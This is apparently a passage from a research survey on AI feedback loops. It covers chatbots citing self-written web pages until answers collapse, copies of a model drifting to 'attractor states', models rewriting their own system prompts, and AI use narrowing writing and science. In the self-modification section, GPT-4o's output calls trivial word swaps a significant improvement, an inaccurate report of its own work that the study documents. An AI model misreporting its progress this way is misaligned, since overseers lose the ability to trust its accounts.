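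Much of the outcome depended on chance. In nine repeats of the Twitch question, different streamers survived each time. Even items that appeared in all ten of the first answers dropped out in 7–10% of cases. A chain that no longer depended on its starting point would not preserve early chance differences. The process looks more like random drift, sped up by the model's tendency to cite its own output. The loss of variety can fairly be called "collapse", though it affects the documents rather than the model's weights.

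These results show only what could happen to search-based chatbots. The simulated pool never received new human articles. In June 2026, the detector classified 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions as AI-written, up from 39% in January, but nobody knows how many of those pages came from ChatGPT's own answers.

### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of a model talk to each other, the prompt for each reply is the conversation so far. In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended towards what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. More than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). This may happen because each reply is slightly more positive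 than the last, so a small bias grows over many turns.

Some newer models do something similar. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), two Chinese models (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 began using spiritual or symbolic language in the first half of a dialogue and kept using it. A language model classified each dialogue into one of six set phases, so it may have missed endings that fit none of them.

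The usual topic depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%), and uncertainty for Claude Mythos Preview (50%). Because the conversations had no assigned subject, they show which topics the models drift towards.

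Ko and Geiping had each of seven models debate a copy of itself on 20 assigned controversial questions for 20 turns, with one copy supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The different models' debates began similarly but became more typical of each model as they went on. For every model, the average squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model was at least 1.5 times the spread of its own final replies. Ko and Geiping found a similar pattern when both copies had neutral roles and when they repeated selected debates with different random seeds.

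Debates on assigned topics converged in style, but not necessarily in subject. Before comparing replies, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average reply for each topic, which removed most of the differences between subjects and left mainly each model's manner, such as Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the discussion itself. Conversations without an assigned topic often converged in subject as well as style.

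Some conversations end in a loop. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes versions of Olmo, an open model, that exchanged empty courtesies and were repeating the same two messages by turn 11 at the latest. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem excludes alternating chains like this one. In another case in the post, farewells took up 30–50% of the turns. The experiment required a reply each time, so some of the repetition may have occurred because the models had nothing left to say but could not end the conversation.

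### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models a way to end the loop. Each model started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chat model before a conversation. It could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare the work finished. In some runs the task was to become "better", in others it was to become happier, and in the rest there was no particular task. Each model did three runs of each kind, usually with a limit of 20 rounds.

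Stroganov then checked some of the changes from the runs in which the model was asked for a better version. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one, and a copy of the model picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs declared finished | Drafts rejected | New prompt better / worse / no clear difference |
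|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped after one to three rounds. It tested its drafts, rejected most of them and reported that it could find no further improvement, so this was a decision to stop rather than a collapse. The audit offers modest support for stopping early. Most of the Claude models' gains came from the first prompt they adopted, and of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse and two were indistinguishable. But the samples are small, and stopping doesn't prove that a model had found the best prompt.

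GPT-4o's longest run is a clear case of stagnation. Stroganov let it continue for 101 rounds, and its output never indicated that it was finished. The prompt stayed at 200–300 words while about 30% of its distinct words changed each round. In one round, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", and the output described the result as a significant improvement. The search would have looked active if measured by variety in wording, but none of the 20 audited changes detectably affected the answers.

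The task also affected when models stopped. They declared 15 of 18 runs finished when they had no goal, but only 7 of 18 when the goal was to improve. Whether a model declares convergence therefore depends on the model and its instructions as well as the quality of the prompt.

Models that revise their own drafts show a related weakness. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It corrected meaning less reliably and pulled the text towards the reviser's way of writing. They add that without outside feedback, models are largely unable to correct their own reasoning and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones.

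### Writers and scientists

People can complete the loop by publishing ideas or phrases they picked up from a model. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, point out that this can narrow what people write even if nobody retrains a model. The published text may also become training data and so affect later models.

In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, access to AI-generated ideas raised the rated creativity of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser assigned access at random, so the effect is causal. Both results can occur together. For example, if ten writers each have a different idea rated 5 out of 10, and all of them replace it with the same AI idea rated 7, every story improves while the number of ideas falls from ten to one.

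Liapis and Panagopoulos cite other studies with similar results. Writing with a chat-trained model made different people's texts more similar in content, and brainstorming with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas across users. AI suggestions also moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Most of these studies covered a single session, so they measure one step of the loop and don't show whether the effect grows when people read and reuse each other's AI-assisted work. A preprint on speech comes closer to showing this. It found that words typical of language models had become more common in unscripted talk since ChatGPT's release, and that brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them.

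The main evidence about science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify the papers that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

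To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues mapped papers by meaning and measured the width of the area that each sample covered. Samples of papers that used AI typically covered an area 4.63% narrower than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists who followed up on the AI papers also engaged with each other's work 22% less than those who followed up on other papers.

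These findings are correlations. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes AI a more likely cause, but differences in funding or ambition could still explain part of it. The narrower range comes from comparing papers that use AI with papers that don't. AI suits fields with plenty of data, so papers that use it might cluster there without causing anyone to abandon another topic. AI papers were also only 0.75% of the total, so the 4.63% figure doesn't measure a narrowing of science as a whole. Most of the period also predates chatbots, and the most common methods included image-recognition networks and older statistical techniques, which don't take their own output as input the way a picture loop does.

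A later study, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), found a shift in the opposite direction after the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Comparing two groups before and after a specific event gives better evidence of cause than comparing AI users with everyone else, though it assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Early-stage drug development has not yet moved towards the newly mapped proteins.

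### What restored variety and what only delayed its loss

Varied starting points and higher temperatures did little to change where the picture loops ended up. A varied start affects only the beginning of a chain, and a higher temperature changed the size of the steps more than their destination. Changing the instruction that the model follows at every step can have a much larger effect, as it did when Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications" instead of "a small mutation" in the program-altering chains.

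Introducing self-written documents more slowly hardly helped. Replace One collapsed about as often as Replace All, and keeping the original pages available in the Search version reduced the collapse rate for lists only from 88% to 77%. Retrieving smaller passages made collapse less likely, and longer answers slowed it. Excluding all self-written articles prevented collapse, but that is hard to do. An AI detector would miss a human-written article that repeats the chatbot's answer, and Druck and Smith found that one self-written document could be enough to cause collapse. They also suggest removing near-duplicates from search results and instructing the model to give varied answers, but they haven't tested either.

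When Ko and Geiping paired different models in conversation, each moved towards where its partner's conversations usually end. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted most easily. Mixing models therefore adds possible endings but doesn't stop the convergence. It may help even less if the models draw on the same material. Druck and Smith cite a simulation in which different models using one database became more alike over time.

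Hintze and colleagues recommend keeping people involved, but none of their loops included a person. The closest evidence they cite comes from drawing experiments, in which pictures passed one way along a chain of people became simpler, while partners who could respond to each other kept more variety. But variety falls faster when people keep only the best-looking images, as in the retraining loops.

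*The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago project page for a study by Hao and colleagues, proposes AI that helps scientists make new observations as well as analyse existing data. AlphaFold doesn't make new observations, but it provided structures for proteins that had none, and basic research on those proteins grew.
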